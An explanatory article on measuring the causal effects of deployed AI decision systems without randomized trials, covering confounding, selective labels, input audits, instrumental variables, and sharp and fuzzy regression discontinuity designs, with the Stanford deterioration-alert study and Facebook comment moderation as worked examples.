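# Measuring the causal effects of deployed AI decision systems without randomized trials

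## Why a system's records do not show its effects

Hospitals use software to predict which patients will deteriorate, courts use it to predict which defendants will miss a hearing, and schools use it to predict which pupils will drop out. Employers use it to sort job applications before a recruiter opens them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 figure that more than 60% of the US population lives in places that use risk assessment tools in criminal cases. This software is one part of a decision system, which also includes the threshold at which the model's output triggers an action, how that output appears on screen, and the people who act on it.

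The purpose of a causal audit is to determine what a decision system changes, such as whether fewer patients die than would have died without an alert, or whether courts jail more, fewer or different people. The organisation that runs the system can rarely find this out from its records, even when they include every score and every decision. The records show how well the scores predicted what happened, but predictive accuracy is a poor guide to the system's effects. Liu and colleagues note that deployed systems sometimes fail to improve people's health, schooling or job prospects even though their models were accurate on the training data.

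### From inputs to outcomes

Hiring software from the vendor pymetrics follows the usual sequence. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the vendor's records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games. A model scores their play between 0 and 1, and the software labels applicants above 0.5 "recommend" and those below it "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications received the "do not recommend" label. The employer then decides whom to interview and, later, whom to hire.

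The inputs, score, threshold, recommendation, human decision and outcome can each change while the model stays the same. Some pymetrics clients preferred a red, yellow and green display to the two labels, and others asked for five tiers. Thresholds also vary. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face recognition product, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU should have used the 99% confidence threshold it recommended for public safety work. The ACLU answered that it had used the product's default of 80%. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) cites the episode as a reason to audit systems as people use them in practice. The default threshold is a reasonable guess at that use.

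The human steps in the sequence are often the least documented. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) divides the work of Barcelona's public employment agency into seven stages. An analyst translates an employer's vacancy into search terms, a commercial platform returns some of the candidates, and the analyst picks a shortlist from them. Nobody records why the analyst chose those terms or those people. The records show an override, a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation, only if they include both the recommendation and the decision.

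### The effect of what, compared with what

The system has several parts, so "the effect of the AI" can mean several things. In a court that scores defendants before trial, it could mean any of the following.

| What changes | The comparison |
|---|---|
| The model | A new model against the old one, with the same threshold, display and judges |
| The displayed score | Judges who see the score against judges who do not |
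| The recommendation | The label "detain" against the label "release" for the same defendant |
| The action | Detention against release |
| The whole package | The court with the software, the training and the new rules against the court as it was |

These effects can differ in size and even in direction. Detention may prevent some offences while the displayed score prevents none, because judges ignore it. Similarly, in an employment service pilot that Behncke and colleagues reported in 2009, randomly selected caseworkers could consult a tool that suggested the best labour market programme for each jobseeker. They largely ignored its suggestions, so the tool could add little, whatever effect the programmes had. Liu and colleagues also raise the reverse possibility, that a weak predictor might improve outcomes because its introduction brings closer oversight or more consistent decisions. And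 US courts often adopted risk scores during wider reforms of bail and prosecution, so a fall in the jail population may be due entirely to the other reforms.

Estimating a model's effect also requires a careful account of how the agency would decide without it. An agency with no model allocates housing or decides whom to jail using rules, priority categories and staff discretion, rather than at random. Johnson and Zhang (2022) named this alternative the "bureaucratic counterfactual". A biased model may still be an improvement if the agency's decisions would be more biased without it.

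A study's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to measure. It specifies the intervention, the alternative it is compared with, and the population. An auditor has to define the estimand before choosing a method, because two careful audits of the same court can correctly report different numbers if their estimands differ.

### An alert that seems to do harm

In a hypothetical hospital, software scores 1,000 patients and raises an alert for the 100 with the highest scores. Of those 100, 20 deteriorate. Of the other 900, 27 do. The records therefore show a deterioration rate of 20% among patients with an alert and 3% among the rest.

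The software picked out patients who were already in danger, so the records are not evidence that alerts make people ill. Less obviously, the records also cannot show whether the alert helped. That depends on two potential outcomes for each patient, the outcome with the alert, written Y(1), and the outcome without it, written Y(0). Only one of them ever occurs, so we can never observe the effect on a single patient, Y(1) − Y(0).

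Suppose that 30 of the 100 would have deteriorated without the alert. Then it spared ten of them, and its effect on the patients who received it is a reduction of 10 percentage points. The observed gap of 17 points is the sum of two quantities:

observed gap (+17) = effect of the alert on alerted patients (−10) + gap that would have existed anyway (+27)

The last term, 30% minus 3%, comes from confounding, which is a difference between treated and untreated cases that also affects the outcome. Now suppose instead that only 15 of the 100 would have deteriorated without the alert. The alert then raises the deterioration rate by 5 percentage points, perhaps because it led doctors to order risky treatment, but every entry in the hospital's database is the same as before.

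The records also make the model look less accurate when staff respond better to its alerts. In the helpful version, 30 of the 100 alerts were correct warnings, but ten of those patients recovered because a nurse came in time, and the records list those ten alerts as false alarms.

Even this calculation relies on the assumption that the alerts have no effect on the 900 patients who had none, which may be wrong. When outside researchers tested the widely used Epic Sepsis Model in 2021, it raised alerts on 18% of hospitalised patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Nurses who answer that many alerts have less time for other patients, so the system also affects the "untreated" group.

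The standard remedy for confounding is to compare similar cases, such as patients with the same age, blood pressure and laboratory results, some with an alert and some without. This is difficult for different reasons depending on whether the auditor studies the software's output or a person's decision. If the software computes the alert from recorded inputs alone, the auditor knows everything that went into it, but patients with identical inputs always receive the same result, so the auditor cannot find matching patients with and without an alert. Statisticians call this a lack of overlap. If a person makes the decision, similar cases do receive different treatment, but often for reasons that nobody recorded, such as a defendant's demeanour or a nurse's unease.

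Hidden reasons for a pattern in decisions are easy to miss, even when researchers check for them. In 2011 Danziger and colleagues reported that parole judges ruled favourably in about 65% of cases at the start of a session and in almost none just before a food break. They tested whether the order of the cases was related to their merits and found no sign that it was. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a textbook chapter, describes a follow-up investigation which found that prisoners without a lawyer came last in each session and succeed far less often. Hunger may have influenced the judges, but the order of cases was confounded with legal representation, which according to the chapter invalidates the original conclusion.

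### Outcomes that never occur

The hospital has an outcome on file for every patient, but in many other settings the decision itself prevents the outcome from occurring. A defendant whom a judge detains before trial cannot skip a court date and has little opportunity to commit a new offence. The court therefore learns whether a prediction was right only for the people it released. This problem, in which outcomes exist only for cases that received a certain decision, is called selective labels.

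Suppose software rates 300 defendants as high risk. Judges detain 200 of them and release 100, and police later rearrest 25 of those released. A critic says three quarters of the software's warnings were false. A defender replies that the judges released the defendants who had a steady job or family in the courtroom, and that the other 200 would have done much worse. The records do not show who is right, because they do not show what the 200 would have done if released. The rearrest rate if all 300 had been released could be anywhere from about 8% (25 in 300), if none of the 200 would have been rearrested, to 75% (225 in 300), if all of them would have been.

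Banks face the same gap, because they never see whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid. Research that Liu and colleagues cite found that testing credit models on approved applicants misstates the models' accuracy and fairness for all applicants. In hiring, even more data can be missing. The Barcelona agency has no record of which candidates the platform filtered out and does not systematically track what happens to those it puts forward, so Galdón-Clavell lacked outcomes for both groups.

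### Testing outputs and measuring consequences

Much of what is called algorithm auditing avoids these difficulties by testing how a system responds to its inputs instead of measuring its effects. The auditor feeds the system invented inputs, changes one feature at a time and observes the output. The method comes from correspondence studies, in which economists and sociologists sent employers pairs of fictitious résumés that differed only in the applicant's name.

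Several audits from 2026 do this on a large scale. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 language models to act as hiring managers and gave each 24,024 pairs of profiles, identical except for names that Americans associate with Black or White people. GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, advanced profiles with White-associated names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured those profiles, and nine advanced profiles with Black-associated names more often, by up to 3.01 points. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) had 12 models choose among five invented hotels with randomly assigned features. A top guest rating raised a hotel's chance of selection by 31.6 points, and a high price lowered it by 30.0. Being listed first was worth about $12 a night. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for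 Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) uses a related method to audit one decision at a time. It replaces the features that reveal a candidate's sex, race or age with those of the advantaged group, scores the candidate again and flags any decision that changes.

Audits measure the causal effect of an input on a system's output, often very cleanly, because the auditor controls the inputs. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes most such studies as tests of blindness, which check whether a decision maker directly uses a sensitive attribute. It treats the impact of decisions on people as a separate subject with its own methods.

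An audit of a system's recommendations does not measure their effect on decisions, which also depends on how people use them. Suppose an audit finds that screening software recommends one group of applicants 2 percentage points more often than another, equally qualified group. If an employer interviews 60% of the people the software recommends and 10% of the rest, the gap in interview rates is 2 × (0.6 − 0.1), or 1 percentage point. With the same software and the same audit result, an employer that ignores the recommendations would have no gap, and one that interviews everyone recommended and nobody else would have the full 2-point gap.

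The output also does not show what the software replaced. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), the field experiment that Gao and colleagues used as their template, found that large US employers called back applicants with White-coded names 1.6 percentage points more often than those with Black-coded names. Switching to a neutral model might reduce discrimination at a firm with that record, but would not at a firm whose recruiters were already even-handed.

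*Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) warns that, without checks against real users, effects found with synthetic profiles may not extend beyond those profiles. The format of the test can also affect the results. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), an audit of decisions by language models, the largest measured effect came from a candidate's position in the list. Although the experiment was fully controlled, its estimate of the effect of instruction wording was confounded because the two racial groups had different applications. The estimate shrank from −0.32 to −0.01 once the auditors accounted for this difference.

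This limitation predates AI decision systems. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 audit studies of racial discrimination in employment, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer. The review found substantial further discrimination after the first callback, which the other studies could not measure.

Researchers with access to a deployed system can find out what it would have recommended in other circumstances, but not what would have happened as a result. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 past applicants through 495 of its models, including models for jobs they had never applied for. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 models. Because the software is deterministic, these runs show what recommendation each applicant would have received from a different model, which normally cannot be observed. They cannot show who would have got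 the job. The researchers say they do not know how hiring managers use the recommendations, though they think an applicant without one is very likely to be rejected.

Auditing the whole organisation does not supply the missing comparison either. Galdón-Clavell examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022 and found that women reached the shortlist for mid-salary jobs at 0.786 times the rate of men. An audit of the platform alone, which is all that New York City's Local Law 144 requires of employers, could have missed this disparity in the overall process. But the data omit qualifications and work experience, and they contain no results from the agency working without the platform, so how much of the gap the software caused remains unknown.

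### When nobody can run a trial

A randomized trial would address confounding directly. If the hospital chose at random which alerts reached a nurse, the patients whose alerts were delivered and those whose alerts were withheld would be alike on average, in both recorded and unrecorded respects, so the difference in their outcomes would estimate the effect of the alert.

Some randomized trials have been run. At Georgia State University, a six-year trial found that an advising programme built on student data raised graduation rates by 7 points. But six years is longer than many models stay in service, and an auditor often cannot run a trial at all. Hospitals hesitate to withhold warnings about patients who may be dying. Releasing some defendants or approving some borrowers regardless of their scores would address the problem of selective labels, but *Testing discrimination in practice* observes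 that such experiments raise ethical concerns and are rare. The law may also restrict trials. A 2011 Kentucky statute told judges to take the risk score into account, which leaves a court little room to withhold it from judges in half of its cases. Where every hospital ward or every user of a platform already has the system, there is no untreated group unless the operator agrees to switch it off for some people, and an outside auditor cannot force the operator to do so.

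Without a randomized trial, researchers can look for situations where something close to chance has already separated similar cases. Two patients may fall just above and just below a threshold, or two similar defendants may come before a strict judge and a lenient one. Some of these accidents provide what economists call an instrument, which is something as good as random that changes which cases are treated and affects the outcome only through that change.

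A recommendation can itself serve as an instrument if chance influences who receives it. Take two groups of 1,000 similar defendants, and let luck attach the recommendation "detain" to everyone in the first group and to nobody in the second. Judges detain 500 people in the first group and 300 in the second. Police later rearrest 180 people from the first group and 200 from the second. The recommendation has thus raised detention by 20 points and lowered rearrest by 2 points. If it affects rearrest only by way of detention, and never pushes a judge towards release, those 20 fewer rearrests must come from the 200 extra detentions:

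effect per added detention = change in rearrest ÷ change in detention = −2 ÷ 20 = −0.10

Detention lowers the chance of rearrest by 10 percentage points among the compliers, the cases whose treatment the instrument changes. Here they are the 200 defendants whom judges detained because of the recommendation and would otherwise have released. The estimate does not apply to the 300 defendants whom judges would have detained anyway, who may well be more dangerous, or to the 500 whom judges released regardless of the recommendation. No one can identify individual compliers, because the court's files do not distinguish them from other detained defendants.

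The example gives two answers about what the system does, each useful to different people. A court deciding whether to keep the recommendation needs to know that it leads to 2 fewer rearrests and 20 more people in jail per 100 defendants scored. A legislator who wants to know what detention itself achieves needs the 10-point figure, and also has to ask whether the people a new law would detain resemble the 200 in the example.

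## Comparing cases on either side of a score threshold

Many decision systems act only when a score reaches a set threshold. If alerts start at 65, for example, a patient who scores 65.1 triggers one and a patient who scores 64.9 does not, even though the two are nearly alike. A regression discontinuity design compares the outcomes of cases just above and just below the threshold.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) compares patients on either side of a score threshold to evaluate an alert at Stanford Hospital in California. The alert relies on the Epic Deterioration Index, a model built into Epic's health records software and used by hundreds of hospitals. Every 15 minutes, the model uses 31 measures from a patient's record to calculate a score between 0 and 100. When a score reached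 65, the system sent the patient's nurse and physician an alert with instructions to hold a short meeting, or huddle. A checklist for the meeting covered the likely cause of the deterioration, the patient's vital signs, possible changes to care and what to do if the patient got worse, but did not require any particular treatment.

The threshold of 65 had no special medical meaning. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021), the project's protocol, describes the hospital's test of the model on 6,232 stays. At that threshold, about one in five flagged patients went on to need intensive care or a rapid response team (an emergency team that comes to the bedside) within 6 to 18 hours, and the flag caught only about one in five of the patients who did. The designers showed staff the flag but not the score, because the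 model was not accurate enough for small differences in score to mean much. Apart from the alert, a doctor therefore had no reason to treat a patient at 64 differently from one at 66.

### The jump at the threshold

Call the score X, the threshold c and the outcome Y, where Y is 1 if the patient's care escalates and 0 otherwise. The score that determines treatment is known as the running variable. The estimand is the difference between two limits:

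effect at the threshold = lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x]

Every patient with a score above 65 has an alert, and no patient with a score below 65 does. E[Y | X = x] is the average outcome among patients with score x. The estimand is the difference between the limits of this average as x approaches 65 from above and from below.

The gap equals the average causal effect for patients at the threshold, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = c], if average potential outcomes are continuous there. Continuity means that the average outcomes with and without an alert would each have changed smoothly as scores passed 65. Patients with higher scores can still be sicker, as long as their risk does not change abruptly at 65. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik, 2019) points out that nobody can test this assumption directly, because it concerns outcomes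 that never occurred.

Statisticians call the design sharp when every case above the threshold receives the treatment and no case below it does. Gallo and colleagues analyzed the Stanford alert as a sharp design. If crossing the threshold only changes the chance of treatment, the analysis requires a further step, similar to the calculation for compliers.

### Drawing two lines

Almost no patient scores exactly 65, so the analyst has to estimate both limits from patients some distance away. Comparing the average outcomes on each side would bias the estimate, because risk rises with score. Suppose that, without alerts, 30% of patients at 65 would need escalation, and that this risk rises by 1 percentage point with each point of score. If scores are spread evenly within 7 points of the threshold, the average risk is 26.5% below it and 33.5% above it. Because of this 7-percentage-point gap, an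 alert that lowered risk by 10 percentage points would appear to lower it by only 3.

Fitting a line on each side solves this problem. In the example, the line from below reaches 30% at the threshold and the line from above reaches 20%, which recovers the true effect. The usual method, local linear regression, has four steps:

1. Choose a bandwidth h, the distance from the threshold within which cases count.
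2. Give each case a weight that falls with its distance from the threshold. The most common rule, the triangular kernel, sets the weight at 1 − |X − c| / h. With a bandwidth of 7, a patient at 65.7 has a weight of 0.9, a patient at 71.3 has a weight of 0.1, and a patient at 73 has none.
3. Fit one weighted straight line to the cases above the threshold and another to the cases below it.
4. Subtract the height of the lower group's line at the threshold from the height of the upper group's line there.

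The choice of kernel usually has little effect on the estimate, but the choice of bandwidth, h, often matters. If risk follows a curve, a straight line fits it badly over a wide range, and the bias grows roughly with h². A narrow range leaves few patients, and the variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/(nh), where n is the number of cases. Standard software picks the bandwidth that minimises the expected squared error. That bandwidth shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/5), so an auditor needs 32 times as many cases to halve it.

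A bandwidth chosen this way allows some bias to gain precision, but a conventional confidence interval is calculated as if there were none. Cattaneo and colleagues therefore recommend an interval that corrects for the estimated bias. The correction can change a study's conclusion. In their main example, they compare Turkish municipalities where an Islamic party narrowly won or lost the mayoralty in 1994, and estimate that a win raised high school completion among young women by 3.0 percentage points. The conventional 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 5.8, but the corrected one runs from −0.3 to 6.3, which includes zero.

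In *Regression Discontinuity Designs*, a blog post on evaluating predictive models, Andrew Wheeler objects that weighted estimates are noisy and can change with minor adjustments to the weights. If outcomes happen to dip just before the threshold and rise just after it, the fitted lines will follow that random variation. Wheeler prefers to fit flexible curves to all the data. This uses more cases, but makes the estimate depend partly on people far from the threshold.

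### The Stanford estimates

Between January 2021 and November 2022, 9,938 adults stayed in the four medical units that introduced the alert. The main analysis used the 963 whose highest score was within 7 points of the threshold of 65. An escalation of care meant a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiopulmonary arrest. Gallo and colleagues estimated that the intervention reduced the risk of escalation by 10.4 percentage points for patients at the threshold, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 20.1.

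| Outcome and method | Bandwidth | Estimate in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation, main analysis | 7.00 | −10.4 (−20.1 to −0.8) |
| Escalation, automatic bandwidth | 6.09 | −11.9 (−22.3 to −1.5) |
| Escalation, curved fit | 10.22 | −14.3 (−26.0 to −2.6) |
| Escalation or death | 8.17 | −7.0 (−16.6 to 2.6) |
| Transfer to intensive care | 6.04 | −7.5 (−16.7 to 1.6) |
| Rapid response call or arrest | 8.24 | −4.1 (−11.3 to 3.1) |
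| Death in hospital | 9.72 | −0.4 (−6.4 to 5.6) |

The main interval barely excludes zero and is compatible with anything from a trivial benefit to a very large one. The study detected no change in deaths, but it could have missed an important one, since the interval for mortality includes a rise of 5 points. Detecting smaller effects would require far more patients.

The finding also depends on combining several outcomes. No component changes significantly on its own, and the confidence interval includes zero when deaths are added to the combined measure. The 2021 protocol listed rapid response calls, intensive care transfers and deaths as separate outcomes, but Gallo and colleagues state that they defined the combined measure in advance. Combining rare events is a normal way to gain precision.

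A fall in escalations does not necessarily mean that patients did better, because staff decide when to call the rapid response team or move someone to intensive care. A huddle may prevent a crisis, or it may lead the team to keep a patient on the ward whom they would otherwise have transferred. The outcome measure counts both as a success. A clear fall in deaths would have supported the view that huddles prevented crises.

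### What each check can detect

Cattaneo and Titiunik's short guide for medical readers, *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (2026), describes checks that can provide evidence against the design but cannot prove it valid. Gallo and colleagues ran several of these checks.

**Other bandwidths.** Varying the bandwidth shows whether the result depends on how many patients the analyst includes. The team set the bandwidth to 7 by hand because they thought an outlying point below the threshold had distorted the automatic choice of 6.09. Choosing by hand can let analysts search for a favourable result, but here it produced a smaller estimate than the automatic choice did. The estimates favoured the intervention at every bandwidth from 1 to 15 points, though the intervals included zero at bandwidths above 9.

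Wider bandwidths normally give narrower intervals, so the estimates must have moved towards zero. Either a straight line fits badly over the wider range, or the large effect close to the threshold is partly chance. The curved fit somewhat supports the first explanation, since it still gave a reduction of 14.3 points at a bandwidth of 10.22. However, every interval in the table is centred on its estimate, as conventional intervals are, which suggests that they omit the correction for bias.

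If nurses adjusted patients' readings to trigger alerts, scores would bunch just above 65, with too few just below. The McCrary test checks for such a jump in the number of cases, and at Stanford it found none. Manipulation was already unlikely because the score combines 31 measures and the alert did not display the score. The test can miss a small jump, and it will also miss movements across the threshold that cancel out, such as when one nurse raises some patients' scores above it and another keeps the same number below.

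To check **covariate balance**, the analyst runs the same regression on a characteristic that the alert cannot have affected, and should find no jump at the threshold. Patients just above the threshold were an estimated 1.5 years older (interval −2.4 to 5.3), and their scores on an index of existing illnesses differed by 0.01 points (−2.8 to 2.8). The time from admission to the highest score differed by 1.2 days (−0.7 to 3.1), but this is a weaker test of balance because an alert could itself change when the highest score occurs. These results are evidence against large differences between the groups, but the intervals are wide enough to include moderate ones, and a check on recorded characteristics may miss differences in unrecorded ones.

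**A placebo test before launch.** The hospital calculated scores for a period before it sent any alerts. Gallo and colleagues repeated the analysis on patients from that period and on patients in units without the intervention, 1,731 of whom lay within the bandwidth. Escalations were 2.7 points higher just above 65, with an interval from −3.7 to 9.1. A drop of 10 points before launch would lie well outside that interval. This is the most informative of the checks because it would detect any older hospital practice that also changed at 65, including one the auditor didn't know about. But it cannot detect a distortion that the alerts create, because nobody in the placebo sample received one.

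Two other checks on Cattaneo and Titiunik's list are easy for any auditor to run. The first repeats the analysis at false thresholds, such as 60 or 70, where no rule changes. Frequent apparent effects there would mean that the method is picking up noise or curvature. The second drops the cases closest to the real threshold, where manipulation is easiest, and tests whether the estimate stays similar.

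### When the alert changes the score

The most serious doubt about the Stanford study is about its running variable. Each patient gets a new score every 15 minutes, but the analysis needs one score per stay. Gallo and colleagues used the highest score, ignoring any recorded after an escalation or death. This correctly identifies who had an alert, since anyone who ever reached 65 has a highest score of at least 65. But the highest score may have been recorded after an alert had already changed the patient's care.

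A patient's score might reach 66 and be on course for 80 without treatment. The alert leads to treatment, the score falls, and the maximum stays at 66, so the patient is counted in the group just above the threshold. The group below the threshold contains no such patients, because nobody in it has had an alert. The comparison therefore includes some very sick people above the threshold but only moderately sick people below it, which makes the alert look less useful than it is.

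Hait (2026), in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, works out the size of this bias in a simplified model with two measurements per patient. If alerts only ever lower later scores, or only ever raise them, then:

bias = relative jump in the number of cases × difference in untreated risk

The relative jump is the difference between the density of patients just above and just below the threshold, divided by the density just above. The alert can change patients' scores and so move some of them into or out of the group just above the threshold. The difference in risk compares these patients with those just below. In one of Hait's examples, the jump is 0.2 and the difference in risk is 10 points, so the bias is 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, and a true reduction of 4 points looks like a reduction of 2.

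In this model, a perfectly smooth count of cases rules out bias, so the bunching test is more useful than it first appears. But a test that finds no significant jump does not show that the jump is zero. And if alerts lower some patients' scores and raise others', the number of patients on each side of the threshold can match even though the types of patient differ. Hait considers this plausible for AI models that read health records, because successful treatment lowers a score while the extra tests that follow an alert may raise it. In an extreme example, alerts move later scores by half the length of the scale, up or down with equal probability. The count is then perfectly smooth, but a true reduction of 4 points appears as an increase of 1.

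Narrower bandwidths do not remove this bias, and more data makes the intervals more misleading. In simulations of the extreme example, the conventional 95% intervals contained the true effect 81.5% of the time with 20,000 patients but only 32.5% of the time with 200,000, because the intervals had narrowed around the wrong value.

Gallo and colleagues raised the problem and gave reasons to think it minor. They saw no bunching, and within the 7-point window there was little or no delay between a patient's first score of 65 or more and their highest score. The lack of delay is weak reassurance, because if alerts quickly brought scores down, the first score of 65 or more would also be the highest.

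Their argument about the direction of the bias is better. They expected that if the alert lowered later scores, the result would be biased towards zero and the true benefit would be larger than 10.4 points. Hait's examples mostly support this. The exception is an alert that slightly raises later scores, which in one example made a true reduction of 4 points appear as 4.36. Ignoring scores after an escalation, which Hait's model leaves out, could understate the benefit further, because a patient whose crisis the alert prevents stays under observation, may later record a much higher score, and so drops out of the comparison near 65. On balance, feedback from the alert seems more likely to have hidden part of a benefit than to have created a false one, but nobody, including Hait, has measured it in the Stanford data.

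An auditor with the full sequence of scores can avoid the problem by using a score from before any alert, such as the first of the stay. Some patients who start below the threshold cross it later, so the auditor has to scale the estimate up. In Hait's simulations, this method recovered the true effect as long as early and late alerts worked equally well, but its standard errors were about twice as large. The Stanford study had 963 patients and an interval that already nearly touches zero, so a loss of precision that large would probably have left its result inconclusive.

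### What the ten points measure

Even if the design is sound, the estimate is of the combined effect of the alert, the huddle and the checklist. Gallo and colleagues say they did not measure the effect of the Epic score in isolation. In terms of the court example, they evaluated something closer to the whole package than to the model.

The distinction matters because the model is not especially accurate. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six warning scores on 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system. It measured how often each score ranked a patient who soon deteriorated above one who did not. The Epic index scored 80.8%, the second-lowest result, while the National Early Warning Score, which staff can work out without a computer, scored 82.9%. A hospital might therefore benefit as much or more by triggering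 huddles with the simpler score. The Stanford study cannot test this, because no patient in it had a huddle triggered any other way.

The effect is also local, meaning that it applies to patients with scores near 65. Among patients with full background data, 771 reached a score of 65, and 421 of those went above 72, which put them outside the main analysis. Gallo and colleagues suggest that staff may already recognise the sickest patients, which would make an alert redundant for them. Multiplying 10.4 points by the number of alerts would therefore give a poor estimate of how many escalations the system prevented. The local effect is more useful to a hospital considering a small change to its threshold, because that would change treatment only for patients near 65.

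### Where the design fails

Stanford's alert suits this design unusually well because its score was finely graded, and staff could not see it and would have struggled to manipulate it. Many decision systems lack these features.

The most obvious threat to this design is that people who know the threshold may change the inputs. A caseworker who thinks a family needs help may re-enter an answer until the risk score crosses the threshold. The families just above it then include those that worried caseworkers most, so comparing them with families just below makes the help look less effective than it is. Cattaneo and colleagues describe a similar problem with parents who appeal a child's exam grade to win a scholarship. Comparing students by their final grades is misleading if the parents who appeal also help their children more in other ways, but comparing them by their original grades remains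 valid. Evaluators of a software system can likewise use the first score it computed, before anyone edited the inputs. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, cites data on school class sizes in Chile, where irregularities of this kind make the design invalid.

Coarse scores cause a different problem. Suppose a court tool rates defendants from 1 to 10 and supervision begins at 7. No defendant scores 6.9, so the closest comparison is between those who score 6 and those who score 7. If the risk of rearrest rises by 4 percentage points with each step and supervision lowers it by 3, the 7s will be rearrested at a rate 1 point higher than the 6s, and supervision will appear harmful. The analyst can correct for the trend by fitting lines through the other scores, but the estimate then depends on an assumption about how risk changes between 6 and 7, where there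 are no cases. The approach that Cattaneo and Titiunik call local randomization, which would treat the 6s and 7s as if chance had sorted them, would give an estimate with the wrong sign in this example.

Several rules may also share one threshold. If a score of 65 triggered both a huddle and hourly checks of vital signs, the jump in outcomes would measure their combined effect, however much data there was at that threshold. Data from another period can sometimes separate the two. *Correcting invalid regression discontinuity designs with multiple time period data* (2024) develops methods that separate a treatment's effect from that of another discontinuity at the same threshold. In the simplest version, the analyst subtracts the jump that existed before the new rule. At Stanford this would change the estimate from −10.4 to −13.1 points, ignoring the different bandwidths. The subtraction assumes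 that the older jump would have stayed the same, and it does not help when both rules start on the same day.

Models that keep learning add another difficulty, because the same patient may score 63 under one version and 66 under the next. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) proposes a regression discontinuity design for such models and tests it in simulations of a tool that predicts cardiovascular risk. An auditor of any updated system needs to know which version produced each score and which threshold applied that day.

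This comparison requires the scores themselves, which are often missing. When Wheeler looked for real criminal justice data to illustrate the method, many agencies that used risk assessments had saved only the final category of low, medium or high. Those records show which side of the threshold each person fell on, but not how close they were to it.

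## Threshold studies of content moderation and school risk scores

At Stanford, every patient whose score passed 65 had an alert and nobody else did. Facebook applies its thresholds less strictly. One of its models scores each comment between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to break the site's rules on violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hides the comment, so other people see it only if they change a setting to show all comments. Above a higher threshold, it deletes the comment and warns the author. But Facebook also deletes some low-scoring comments because users report them, and other software exempts some high-scoring ones. Crossing the higher threshold therefore makes deletion much more likely but not certain. A study that compares cases just above and just below such a threshold uses a fuzzy regression discontinuity design.

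### Dividing one jump by another

An auditor can estimate the effect of deletion in the same way as the effect of detention in the court example, with the side of the threshold as the instrument. The compliers are now the comments that Facebook deletes only if they score above the threshold. If they make up half of the comments there, the probability of deletion jumps by 50 percentage points, and the average outcome jumps by half of deletion's average effect on compliers. Dividing one jump by the other recovers that effect. With X for the score, c for the threshold, Y for the outcome, and D equal to 1 if Facebook deletes the comment and 0 if not:

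effect on compliers at the threshold = (lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x]) ÷ (lim(x↓c) E[D | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[D | X = x])

For example, take 1,000 comments just below the threshold and 1,000 just above it, each by a different author. Facebook deletes 200 of the lower group and 700 of the upper group. Over the next week, the authors in the lower group break the rules 300 times and those in the upper group 250 times. The 500 extra deletions prevented 50 violations, so each prevented 0.1 on average:

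(0.25 − 0.30) ÷ (0.70 − 0.20) = −0.05 ÷ 0.50 = −0.10

Comparing deleted comments directly with surviving ones would bring back confounding, since users tend to report the worst comments.

As in the court example, crossing the threshold must never prevent a deletion and must affect later behaviour only through deletion. If crossing it also put the author's account under review, the ratio would include the effects of the review as well as those of deletion.

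The division also multiplies any error in the outcome jump, by 2 when the probability of deletion jumps by 50 percentage points and by 20 when it jumps by 5. A fuzzy design is therefore of little use if the threshold barely changes what the operator does.

### Deleting and hiding comments on Facebook

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, applied this method to 412 million public comments that US adults posted in English between June and August 2022. In each thread, they found the first comment that scored within 0.05 of a threshold and counted how many later comments Facebook hid or deleted. They did the same for each user, over follow-up periods of 7 to 28 days. When they repeated the analysis on activity before the scored comment, they found no significant jumps at the thresholds, as a valid design requires.

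| Where the count was taken | Effect of deletion on later moderation actions (95% interval) | Effect of hiding (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Threads with up to 20 earlier comments | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) | 0.02 (−0.10 to 0.14) |
| The same threads, without the original commenter | −0.88 (−1.53 to −0.22) | 0.05 (−0.07 to 0.16) |
| Longer threads | 2.27 (−3.02 to 7.56) | 0.29 (−0.49 to 1.06) |
| First-time offenders, 7 days | −0.117 (−0.151 to −0.084) | 0.007 (−0.011 to 0.026) |
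| First-time offenders, 28 days | −0.192 (−0.291 to −0.092) | 0.032 (−0.007 to 0.071) |
| Repeat offenders, 28 days | −0.277 (−0.483 to −0.072) | 0.000 (−0.113 to 0.113) |

In short threads, deletion reduced later moderation actions by 0.95, more than half of the average of 1.5 in threads just below the deletion threshold. Most of the reduction remains when the count excludes the original commenter, which suggests that deletion changed what other people wrote. For longer threads, the interval is wide enough to include a reduction three times as large as the one in short threads, so the study does not show that deletion fails there.

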